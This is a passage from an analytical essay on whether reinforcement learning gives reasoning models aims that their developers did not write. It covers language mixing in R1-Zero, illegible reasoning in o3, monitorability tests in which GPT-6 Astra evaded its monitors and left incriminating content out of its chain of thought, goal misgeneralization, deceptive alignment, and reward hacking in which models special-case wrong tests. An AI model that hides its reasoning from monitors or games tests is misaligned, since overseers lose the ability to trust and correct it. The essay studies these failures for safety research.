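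Some later commentary claimed more than the evidence could support. The Center for AI Policy's *A ‘Wake-up Call’ for AI* used the R1 findings to argue for greater transparency and for checks on an AI's "hidden objectives". Greater transparency may well be a good idea, but a model that writes half a sentence in Chinese has not thereby revealed a hidden objective. (It was also DeepSeek's openness about its training and its model's reasoning that let outsiders discuss the problem at all.)

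*Linguistic Imperialism in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the better argument that models write English only because they learned to imitate English text, and that a reward for correct answers does nothing to keep them writing it. The post is right about the reward, but other parts of training keep a model's writing close to human language. GRPO can reinforce only text that the model already writes some of the time, and its penalty for drift discourages sudden changes.

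That second restraint was weak over the long run for R1-Zero because DeepSeek kept updating the reference model. R1-Zero could move a little further from ordinary prose between updates, and the penalty would never pull it back to where it started.

### Which stage of training causes mixing

To find out when mixing begins, Li and colleagues gave the MATH-500 problems, in both Chinese and English, to models from different stages of training and counted how often the models switched languages. They ignored formulas and code, which are much the same in both languages. The table gives their results for questions in Chinese.

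| Model | Latest kind of training | Answers that mix languages | Switches per question | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | pre-training | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | worked examples and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | verifiable rewards | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | verifiable rewards | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | pre-training | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
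| DeepSeek-V3 | worked examples and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | verifiable rewards | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| R1 | verifiable rewards | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese questions but 0.6% of its answers to English ones. Li and colleagues infer that English is the model's dominant language for reasoning. This explanation fits the results better than the idea that the model is developing its own language, because in that case the mixing should have appeared in its English answers too.

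"The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning" concludes that training with verifiable rewards leads models to mix languages. Results from the Qwen models support this. Mixing was rarer than in the base model after training on worked examples and human feedback, which favour text in one language. It was far more common in the models trained on verifiable rewards.

The DeepSeek models support it less well. R1-Zero mixed languages less often than its base model, though Li and colleagues disregard the base model's figures because it tended to ramble irrelevantly without stopping. R1-Zero also mixed less often than R1, even though DeepSeek had trained R1 to keep to one language. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the model's most likely next token, which may hide switches that occur only occasionally when tokens are picked partly at random. But they tested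 R1 in the same way, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The last two columns show that when R1-Zero mixed languages, it switched about twice per answer, which could mean leaving Chinese once and coming back. R1 switched about 16 times per mixed-language answer, yet a smaller share of its text was in the other language. DeepSeek's reward measures the share of words in the target language, not the number of switches, so it penalises one long English passage more than a scattering of English words. R1 is therefore more consistent than R1-Zero by the reward's measure, but much less consistent by the number of switches. The reward may have produced this pattern, but so could other differences between the models, since R1 also learned from worked examples.

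Li and colleagues have stronger evidence from Tina-Open-RS1, because they could examine several checkpoints from a single training run. Language mixing increased steadily over the run. Among responses to the same question, those that mixed languages did better than those in one language, so GRPO reinforced them. The same process probably lengthened R1-Zero's responses. In both cases, GRPO would reinforce a habit even if it merely accompanied correct answers.

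### Whether mixing helps

Some of the switches look useful. Li and colleagues cite a Chinese sentence in which QwQ-32B-Preview uses the English word "undefined" for division by zero. The English word is a single token, while each of the two obvious Chinese equivalents takes two tokens and is more ambiguous. The model also tends to use English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity" and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer". When it gets stuck on a hard problem, it sometimes switches to English completely, but it often still fails to solve the problem.

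To test whether mixing languages matters, researchers prevented a model from producing any English tokens when it answered Chinese questions. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH-500 but rose on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination. They also trained a small classifier to predict whether switching languages at a given point would help, and using it to guide the model raised accuracy by 2.92 percentage points.

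Li and colleagues conclude that mixing is "a strategic reasoning behavior". Their Gaokao result makes it look more like a habit, because the model kept switching to English on questions it answered better in Chinese. The loss on MATH-500 may also reflect how the model learned mathematics rather than a weakness of Chinese as a language for it. Someone who studied statistics in English would probably teach it badly in Chinese for a while, for the same reason.

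In DeepSeek's experiment, the language reward applied throughout training, so the model had time to adjust. Its mathematics performance was about the same with the reward as without it. The two results are compatible if suddenly banning language mixing hurts performance but training a model not to mix has little effect on it. However, the experiments used different models, and there may be other reasons for the difference.

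A broader study found no general benefit from frequent switching. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, collected about 7,000 chains of thought from 15 models, with questions in 18 languages. They measured the density of switching as the chance that a word is in a different language from the one before it. Density had no significant effect on accuracy after they adjusted for the model, the difficulty of the question and the amount of training text available in each language.

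In a larger collection of more than 80,000 chains of thought, Lin and Jurgens found that dense switching was correlated with wrong answers. Right answers were more common when the model reasoned mainly in English, used words with the correct meaning and divided its text more evenly between languages. These are correlations, so dense switching could be either a symptom of difficulty or a cause of error. Li and colleagues had found that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote more on harder problems and switched slightly more often in longer answers.

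Lin and Jurgens also found that models often switch languages to translate a question into one with more training text, or to quote the question in its original language. They compare this to multilingual people falling back on their stronger language. On the evidence so far, mixing sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, and a developer who trains a model not to mix languages would probably not lose much.

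### Reasoning that makes no sense in any language

Reasoning that mixes Chinese and English is not a serious obstacle to oversight, because a bilingual person can read it, and so can the language models that companies use to monitor other models. A chain of thought that nobody can follow in any language would be a more serious problem.

Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that R1 and several other models wrote hard-to-read chains of thought. GPT-4o rated the chains of thought, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read. R1 averaged 4.30, only slightly below R1-Zero's 4.59, although DeepSeek had built R1 partly to be easier to read.

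In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist suspected a technical fault. R1 has open weights, so many companies run copies of it, and Jose's requests had gone to one called Targon. When nostalgebraist repeated the main R1 experiment through another company, Novita, with the same 100 science questions and judge, the average score fell from 4.31 to 2.28. None of the Novita responses scored above 5, whereas 20.3% of the Targon responses had scored 7 or more.

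On the questions where Targon's responses had been hardest to read, Novita's copy also gave fewer wrong answers (48%, compared with 78% for Targon's). The simplest explanation is that Targon had set the model up badly, which caused much of the gibberish.

Jose replied that this was "pretty convincing" and that the paper did not support some of its claims. But he still argued that hard-to-read reasoning might help a model more than no reasoning, even if clear reasoning would help it most. When he collected 100 responses to each of 100 questions, he found very little overall relationship between legibility and correctness. The figure for R1-Zero is now uncertain as well, although DeepSeek's complaint about the model's readability doesn't depend on it.

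Other researchers have deliberately tried to produce hard-to-read reasoning. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports several such experiments, in which some trained models wrote strange text. Their chains of thought usually also contained a little ordinary reasoning that was enough to solve the task, which suggests that the models had not learned to reason in a code.

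### The vocabulary of OpenAI's o3

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, produced the best-known strange text from a widely used model, including phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". It also gave some ordinary words unusual meanings. Andresen reports in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* that "watchers" apparently refers to human overseers, and that people online have begun to call this style "Thinkish".

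In the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, another LessWrong post, researchers disagree about the cause. One participant also suggested that the published examples were extreme, picked from perhaps a thousand. Others replied with word counts. In one, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. The participant then accepted that the odd words were very common.

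Some people think that o3's style is an accident of one company's training. Models from Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others write much more normally, and some of these are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. They also think unreadable text is inefficient. Repeating "disclaim" does not help solve an equation, so competent training should remove such repetition.

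A researcher who helped produce the o3 measurements thinks instead that reasoning drifts away from ordinary language by default, and that other models stay readable because their developers train them to. This is possible, since companies seldom publish such details. Nostalgebraist objected that if undisclosed training can explain every readable model, no readable model could count as evidence against the theory. The criticism is fair, but it leaves the question open. To settle it, someone would have to take a base model whose training text contained no reasoning by other AI models, train a large model from it for a long time with outcome rewards alone, and publish the results.

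The same researcher reports that OpenAI applied safety training to o3 after the main reinforcement learning, and that part of it acted directly on the chain of thought. The worst repetition seems to have come from this later stage. Before it, o3 was already using words with unusual meanings, but the text was much less repetitive. If this is right, the safety training made o3's reasoning harder to read as a side effect, which matters for the claim that developers can correct unwanted behaviour.

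Language mixing has also appeared in OpenAI's models, which reason mainly in English. A commenter quotes measurements by the testing organisation Apollo Research from OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. In that model's reasoning, 0.55% of tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in their sentences, as QwQ's English words did, and were more frequent when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop.

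Anthropic has noticed a milder change. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, describes the model's reasoning as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret than that of prior models", with more jargon. Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes another passage from Anthropic, which reports illegible reasoning in a few of the company's reinforcement learning environments but little sign of deceptive actions. Belshaw describes the models as seemingly inventing their own internal language. Dense jargon is weak evidence for that, since specialists' private notes can be just as hard to read.

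### Readable text that reveals less

Readable reasoning can still leave out what an overseer needs to know, so developers also measure monitorability, which is roughly how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a chain of thought.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra evaded its monitors in some tests where OpenAI told it to do so. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

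OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from artificial tests like these, and that Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags came partly from reading the model's reasoning, a model that revealed less would also receive fewer of them. The decline also appeared in OpenAI's standard evaluations, not only in tests where the model had instructions to hide something, according to the longer OpenAI report quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

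The cause of this is unknown and may have little to do with outcome rewards, so it would be wrong to treat it as a more advanced form of R1-Zero's language mixing. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, describes another possible cause. Part of Astra's network processes the same information several times before it produces any text, which saves computing power but leaves no written record of those steps. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to such designs.

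Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. If they did, people would be unable to read a model's reasoning because engineers had designed it that way. This supports the view that developers control their systems, but it is not very reassuring. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much step-by-step reasoning a design allows without a written record, so that companies can disclose it.

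Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct July's attack on Hugging Face. LeCun blamed that attack on poor sandboxes. Even if he is right, developers have to find out what happened before they can fix a failure, and readable reasoning helps them do that.

### Can a small reward solve the problem?

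There is a strong case for treating language mixing as harmless. Bilingual people also mix languages, often for the same reasons, and a reader who knows both languages can still follow the reasoning. DeepSeek noticed the problem, wrote a one-line formula and kept the distilled model's language stable with little loss of performance. I can't think of a better example from R1's development to support the correction claim.

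Language mixing was unusually easy to correct because anyone reading a transcript could see it and a program could measure it by counting words. No comparable formula exists for measuring jargon, ordinary words used with private meanings, or omitted steps. A developer could ask another AI model to judge whether the reasoning is clear, but that would encourage the reward hacking that led DeepSeek to avoid learned judges for R1-Zero.

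Nothing in an outcome reward keeps reasoning readable. DeepSeek's own experiment supports this, because the distilled model lost consistency when only correctness was rewarded. That doesn't mean reasoning will become unreadable. Most current models still write recognisable prose after a great deal of reinforcement learning, though outsiders can't tell how much of this is due to the text they were trained on beforehand and how much to deliberate correction.

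DeepSeek used the language reward during training, but the reward is not part of the model files it published. Someone who downloads a distilled model and trains it further by rewarding only correct answers would be repeating the half of DeepSeek's experiment in which language consistency deteriorated. They could add the language reward themselves, since DeepSeek published the formula, but only if they knew about the problem and cared enough to fix it.

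## Whether learned behaviour shows an objective

R1-Zero's rechecking, longer reasoning and mixed languages show how it works, while the dispute about losing control of AI is about what systems pursue. Anyone who wants to use these behaviours against the claim that developers set objectives has to get from one to the other, roughly like this:

1. DeepSeek's reward did not ask for these behaviours.
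2. Training with that reward made R1-Zero behave in these ways.
3. So DeepSeek did not fully specify how R1-Zero behaves.
4. So DeepSeek did not fully specify what R1-Zero pursues.

The reward did not specify the behaviours, and the evidence that training produced them is strongest for longer reasoning and weakest for language mixing. But even one such behaviour is enough to show that DeepSeek did not fully specify how the model behaves. The weak step in the argument is the last one, which infers what the model pursues from how it behaves.

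### New methods and new aims

Suppose a restaurant pays a courier for each meal he delivers. He later starts cutting through a hospital car park and whistling, though nobody told him to do either. On the new route he is still trying to get the meal to the customer, but the whistling isn't aimed at anything.

Rechecking and longer reasoning resemble the car park example, because they often help the model reach the correct answer. Mixing languages sometimes resembles it too, as when a model uses a precise English term in a Chinese solution, and sometimes resembles the whistling example. The conclusion about what R1-Zero pursues also requires the premise that some result other than correct answers better explains the model's choices, and none of the three behaviours supports that premise. People who consider the behaviours benign can make this reply, and I think it succeeds.

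However, the reply shows only that R1-Zero's behaviour is compatible with the pursuit of correct answers, which is less than a defender of the authorship claim would need. This compatibility is almost guaranteed because training reinforced whatever accompanied correct answers. The behaviour would also be compatible with any other aim that earned the same rewards.

An agent can also keep using a learned method after it stops being useful. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a maze game with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key and was the only way to earn a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The researchers then reversed the ratio. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although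 half of them were now useless. Sometimes, instead of opening chests, it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

In training, collecting keys was a means of opening chests. Afterwards, collecting keys was the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour. That agent was far simpler than a language model, and nobody has shown that rechecking has become an end in itself for R1-Zero. But a behaviour that is only a means on the training problems may become an end in other settings.

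Developers can also confuse means and ends. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. DeepSeek mostly avoided this mistake with R1-Zero. If it had rewarded rechecking, the model could have been rewarded for pointless checks. DeepSeek rewarded the answer instead, so training could reinforce checking where it helped the model answer correctly.

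### What a reward does to a model

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed the opposite inference, that a reward which describes the task accurately will give the model the matching aim, in the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target".

He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the robot's network, strengthening whatever processing led to the rubbish going in the bin, such as recognising a crisp packet or closing the gripper. The robot doesn't need to represent the button for this to work, let alone want it pressed. If the robot later learned about the button, it would not automatically try to seize it, because training had strengthened its tendencies to deal with rubbish.

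R1-Zero's training was similar, since the scores went to GRPO and were not part of the text the model was working on. The reward is a cause of the model's tendencies, but whether it also describes them depends on what the model was doing when it earned the reward.

This argument undermines the common fear that a system trained on rewards must end up wanting the reward itself and will take control of whatever supplies it. It also undermines the authorship claim on the other side of the dispute, because writing a reward does not by itself set the system's aim.

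According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, the essayist Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Part of this disagreement is about wording. Reward is part of the training objective, but Turner's claim is about whether reward is the result that best explains the trained model's choices.

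The rest of the disagreement is about facts, and language models have weakened Turner's position on them. In 2022 he reasoned that a system starting reinforcement learning would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But a base model is trained on web text, which probably includes discussions of rewards, examiners and AI systems that seek high scores. It can write about pleasing a grader from the start of reinforcement learning, and if such writing happens to accompany high scores, training can make it more common. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than before. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a model that reliably chooses a higher score over a finished task.

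Turner also distinguishes models that pursue reward for its own sake from models that only find loopholes. A model that writes the expected outputs into its program so that it passes its tests has found an unintended way to succeed, but this doesn't show that the model would tamper with its own score if it could. Reasoning models have often exploited such loopholes, but Turner considers this poor evidence that they pursue reward for its own sake.

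### Searches that nobody wrote

Turner's argument leaves open what a trained network does internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers one possibility, that training produces a network that runs its own search.

"Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because a person did the searching for a shape that would work. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for parameters that score well. If the network it produces also searches for plans that score well on some internal objective, the network is a mesa-optimizer and that objective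 is its mesa-objective ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta").

Programmers write the training objective, but they do not write the mesa-objective. Training settles on whatever internal objective performed well in the training situations. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Its reward is

R = 1 if it reaches a door, 0 otherwise

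but on those mazes an agent would do just as well with

R′ = 1 if it reaches something red, 0 otherwise.

In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent trying to reach a door would go to a different place from one trying to reach something red. The reward was correct in every training maze, so a developer who checked the reward code would find nothing to fix. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the training objective the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is matching the training objective to what people want.

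LeCun's guarantee depends on engineers writing the objective for his machine's search. A mesa-optimizer would search with an objective that nobody wrote, so the guarantee would not apply.

It is much less clear that current language models fit this description. R1-Zero's chains of thought can resemble a search, because the model tries one approach, judges it and tries another. But this resemblance does not show that the network contains an explicit objective for ranking the options. Hubinger and colleagues say that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers are very poorly understood. They use the analogy with human evolution, but warn that it would not survive intense scrutiny. Their paper shows that a correct reward could produce a different aim, but offers little evidence about how often this happens.

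### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues showed that it can happen, and their experiments don't depend on any theory about what goes on inside the network. Their best-known test uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. The game generates new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few.

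During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it. For the test, the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines it as behaviour in new situations that competently advances a high-level goal other than the intended one. Competence distinguishes it from ordinary failure. An agent that fell into the first pit would also have missed the coin, but its failure would not have suggested that it was pursuing a different goal. The same paper warns that making a system more capable does not necessarily fix the problem and can make it worse, since a better planner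 with the wrong goal will pursue that goal more effectively.

More than one objective could still explain why the agent goes to the end of the level. It might have been heading for the wall, which stood beside the coin in every training level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by building levels in which the agent could pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, so "move right" explains its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

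A developer can argue that the training levels were badly chosen, and the experiment supports this. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. The reward had not changed, and the coin was still at the right-hand end in most training levels. This strongly supports the correction claim, at least where the developer already knows which two things the agent might be confusing.

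Another of their experiments was less encouraging. They trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then retrained agents with the cheese placed at random within increasingly large regions around the corner. This made the corner an imperfect guide to where the cheese was, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

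None of these agents was a language model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* mentions a speculative case involving OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, which competently answered questions about committing crimes. Perhaps its rewards were sound and it learned to be helpful in a broader sense than its developers intended. But the rewards may also have been flawed, and this conjecture is much weaker evidence than an experiment in which researchers can move the coin.

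### Does training usually find the intended aim?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think that such examples give a misleading picture of deep learning. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they attack the argument that, because many different aims would earn a high reward in training and only a few are the intended one, training will probably produce an unintended aim. (Their immediate target is a version about scheming, in which an AI hides its aims in order to gain power.)

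They reply with a parody. Researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers, out of 100 million possible problems. A vast number of functions give the right answer to all 992, and almost all of those functions get nearly all the other problems wrong. If training picked one at random, the network would be useless on new problems, but it learned to add. Other researchers have deliberately produced networks that are almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. These networks lie close to the ones that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training does not produce them. In one illustration, ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

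So the number of possible wrong aims matters very little compared with which aims training favours. Belrose and Pope say that training strongly favours generalising as people want, since deep learning would otherwise have no economic value. The CoinRun result partly supports them, because countless strange policies would have fitted the levels with randomly placed coins, and the agent learned the sensible one.

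But CoinRun also shows that training can favour a simpler aim over the intended one. Moving right is easier to learn than recognising a coin. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to detect than the intended goal or that provide more frequent guidance. Four-digit addition, by contrast, has no obvious shortcut that gives correct answers to all 992 problems. I think the disagreement is about how often real tasks resemble CoinRun and how often they resemble addition.

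Belrose and Pope reject the idea that an AI has a true goal stored somewhere inside it. They think a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people describe some patterns of behaviour as pursuing a goal. They discuss Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog is snapping at flies or at small black dots. In the frog's usual surroundings these are the same, and they think it is a mistake to look for a further fact about what the frog is really aiming at. Evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

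This is a sensible way to think about goals, and it fits the idea of a pursued objective, but it does not solve the problem. If someone rolls small black pellets past the frog, it matters a great deal to the frog whether it snaps at them, whatever philosophers decide about its inner goal. The reassurance also depends on knowing which situations a system is "likely to meet", and developers release language models to millions of people who use them for tasks that nobody anticipated.

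Pope and Belrose argued in "AI is easy to control" that training tends to remove hidden aims, because the circuitry that serves a secret plan could be doing something useful instead. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answers in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and millions of other thoughts don't erase it. This comparison is only weak evidence about language models, since he thinks brains learn differently. He finds many of the essay's optimistic claims plausible for AI trained like the language models of 2023, which got most of their inclinations from predicting text. His main objection is that the claims may not apply to AI that learns mostly by reinforcement.

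R1-Zero lies between these cases, because it began as a text predictor and was then trained at length with reinforcement learning. Belrose says the argument also applies to AI that doesn't resemble a language model, provided that developers can adjust its parameters directly. Either way, training can remove an aim only if that aim reduces the reward. If an unintended aim earns exactly as much reward as the intended one, the algorithm favours neither, although the network's own tendencies may still favour one of them.

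Developers can make a system more likely to learn the intended objective by changing which situations count most in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average reward with training to minimise the worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the reward a system earned in a situation and the most it could have earned. Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand end in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, but it may lose all the reward in that one level. A method that concentrates on regret will keep training on that level.

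The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training comes close to maximizing average reward, but not when it comes close to minimizing worst-case regret. In experiments with simple grid worlds, a standard method based on average reward produced goal misgeneralization. Existing methods based on regret were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal policy. The result supports the correction claim and shows that developers affect the aim through the choice of training objective as well as the reward. Training based on regret helps only if some of the available training situations distinguish the intended aim from its rivals.

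### Two policies and an answer key

R1-Zero's task can show how a reward fails to distinguish between aims. One policy might work out each problem and give the answer it finds, while another might give whatever answer it guesses the verifier will accept.

Suppose DeepSeek scores two models on 100 problems, one that tries to solve each problem and one that tries to guess what the answer key says. If all 100 keys are correct and both models succeed, each earns 100 points, because the answer in the key is always the true answer. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell the models apart.

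Now suppose that five of the keys are wrong. The solver earns 95. The guesser of keys can earn 100 if it can predict the mistakes, and the reward then favours the policy that DeepSeek would not want. The guesser might predict them if the keys came from a textbook whose misprints were in its training text, or if whoever typed them often dropped a minus sign.

Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at a problem give the true answer and one omits the minus sign, as the answer key does. GRPO would strongly reinforce that one attempt and slightly discourage each of the other 15. A few random errors in the key would do little harm, because the model's attempts would rarely match them, but errors with a pattern could teach the model that pattern.

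When the answer keys are correct, the solver is probably also the easier policy to learn. A model has to solve most of the problems to predict the keys to thousands of them in mathematics, and predicting the verifier as well would be extra work for no extra reward. This is a good reason to expect R1-Zero's mathematics training to produce something close to a solver, and it is the kind of consideration Belrose and Pope have in mind. It is a weaker reason for multiple-choice questions, where a model can learn which options tend to be right.

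### Correct labels and worse behaviour

Correct keys may not be all a developer needs. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner tested whether a model could learn to cheat from examples in which it never cheated.

Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case, for instance by returning 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The researchers counted such special cases as hacks. When they told the model to pass the tests even if this required a special case, and that it would not be rewarded otherwise, it hacked 28% of the time.

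They then discarded the hacks. They sampled ten responses per problem so they could choose honest ones, filtered the results with another language model, and checked many of the remainder by hand, removing two or three hacks the filter had missed. This left 146 examples, all with honest solutions. They trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate these examples after deleting the instruction that had encouraged hacking, so the responses now appeared to answer an ordinary request.

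On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before. When the researchers trained it on its honest solutions without changing the prompt, it hacked less.

The reasoning that preceded the honest solutions is the likely explanation. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was incorrect in 20%. In one example, it considered a workaround for the incorrect tests, then wrote the correct function. Training on that response rewards the honest function but also teaches the model to think about workarounds when nobody has mentioned them.

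Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o hacked more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with, hacked less. But every model hacked more after training with the altered prompt than after training with the original one.

Turner sees the result as a success for his view of reward, because the model had reached the right outcome while thinking about the wrong things, and training strengthened both. A commenter on the post points out that training on written reasoning clearly makes a model more likely to write that reasoning again. Whether it also strengthens the internal processing that originally produced the text is less certain, since a network may find an easier way to produce the same words. The experiment tests the effect on written reasoning, but Turner's theory also depends on the effect on internal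 processing.

The experiment also differs from R1-Zero's training. The researchers used imitation rather than reinforcement learning and tested only one kind of task. The effect also depended on changing the prompt between writing the examples and training on them, and DeepSeek did nothing similar with R1-Zero. Azarbal and colleagues say that their method is almost certainly not the reason leading models hack today. They agreed with commenters that it would be valuable to repeat the training on the solutions without the reasoning, to see whether the effect disappears.

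Even so, the experiment shows that correct outcome labels are not always enough, even when the test problems are of the same kind as the training problems, which was not true of CoinRun. GRPO matters here because it gives every word of a correct response the same credit, including any passage about getting round the tests.

### How to find out what a model pursues

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, objects that they predict alien preferences in future AI without offering a theory that data could contradict. The demand for a testable theory is reasonable, and claims about a particular model's aims can meet it. Such claims can be tested by observing the model in situations where different aims would lead to different behaviour.

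To test whether R1-Zero aims for correct answers or for answers the marker will accept, an experimenter could attach an answer key to each problem and make some keys wrong. A model aiming for correctness would give the true answer, while one aiming for acceptance would copy the key. The problems would have to be easy, such as 17 × 3 with a key of 53, because on a hard problem a sensible solver might trust the key over its own work. The experimenter should also present the same wrong number as a classmate's guess. If the model copies 53 from the key but not from the classmate, acceptance by the marker explains its choices better than correctness does. If it copies 53 from both, it may just be suggestible.

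An experimenter could test whether rechecking has become an end by giving the model problems where rechecking can't help and lowers the score. A model that treats rechecking as a means should stop once it has learned this. If it continued, that alone wouldn't show that rechecking was an aim, since habits persist too. It would be stronger evidence if the model found new ways to recheck when the usual ones were blocked, as the courier would find another route if the hospital closed its car park.

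To test whether a model pursues reward itself, researchers must make it choose between finishing a task without getting a score and getting the score without finishing the task. The model would have to choose the same way across many different tasks to show an objective. Its stated reasons would not be enough, because "I should get a high reward" may only be a phrase it learned from people writing about AI.

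Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to distinguish the pursuit of a wrong goal from plain incompetence. For a path τ that a system takes through its environment, they compare

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible fixed patterns of behaviour d

where η is the weight given to each goal or pattern before seeing any evidence. A system shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new situation and p_agent is, on average, larger than p_device. In a small grid world, a policy that walked reliably to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent with a goal. One that got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of 0.07. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and nobody knows how to list the possible goals of a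 language model. But the principle still applies, since one strange answer is weak evidence of an aim, while many different actions that all lead to the same result are strong evidence.

All of these tests are reliable only if the model doesn't change its behaviour when it is being tested. Hubinger and colleagues use the term deceptive alignment for a mesa-optimizer that understands its training objective but satisfies it only as a means to some other end. Such a model would pass any test it recognised, so researchers would also need to examine its network directly. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* accepts that having a model's parameters is a reason for hope, but warns that research into how they work is slow. DeepSeek published R1-Zero's weights, so outside researchers can at least study the network as well as run the tests.

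## Rewards that can be earned without doing the task

DeepSeek wanted R1 to be helpful in ordinary conversation. No rule can compute helpfulness, so the company trained a second model to score it. With enough training against that score, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. *DeepSeek-R1* calls this reward hacking.

Reward hacking is more direct evidence about a model's objectives than rechecking, long reasoning or mixed languages, which are all compatible with pursuing correct answers. In reward hacking, the model scores well without doing the task. A single case may still be an accident. The fall in programming performance, for example, could have been a side effect of a chattier style rather than the result of an aim. The evidence is stronger if a model can describe what people wanted but still pursues the score in many different settings.

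### A learned judge of helpfulness

To build its judge, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers to the same question. The model judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, so that neither gained from coming first, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference in average score. DeepSeek also kept preferred and rejected answers about equally long across the final dataset of 66,000 pairs, so that the judge would not simply learn to favour length.

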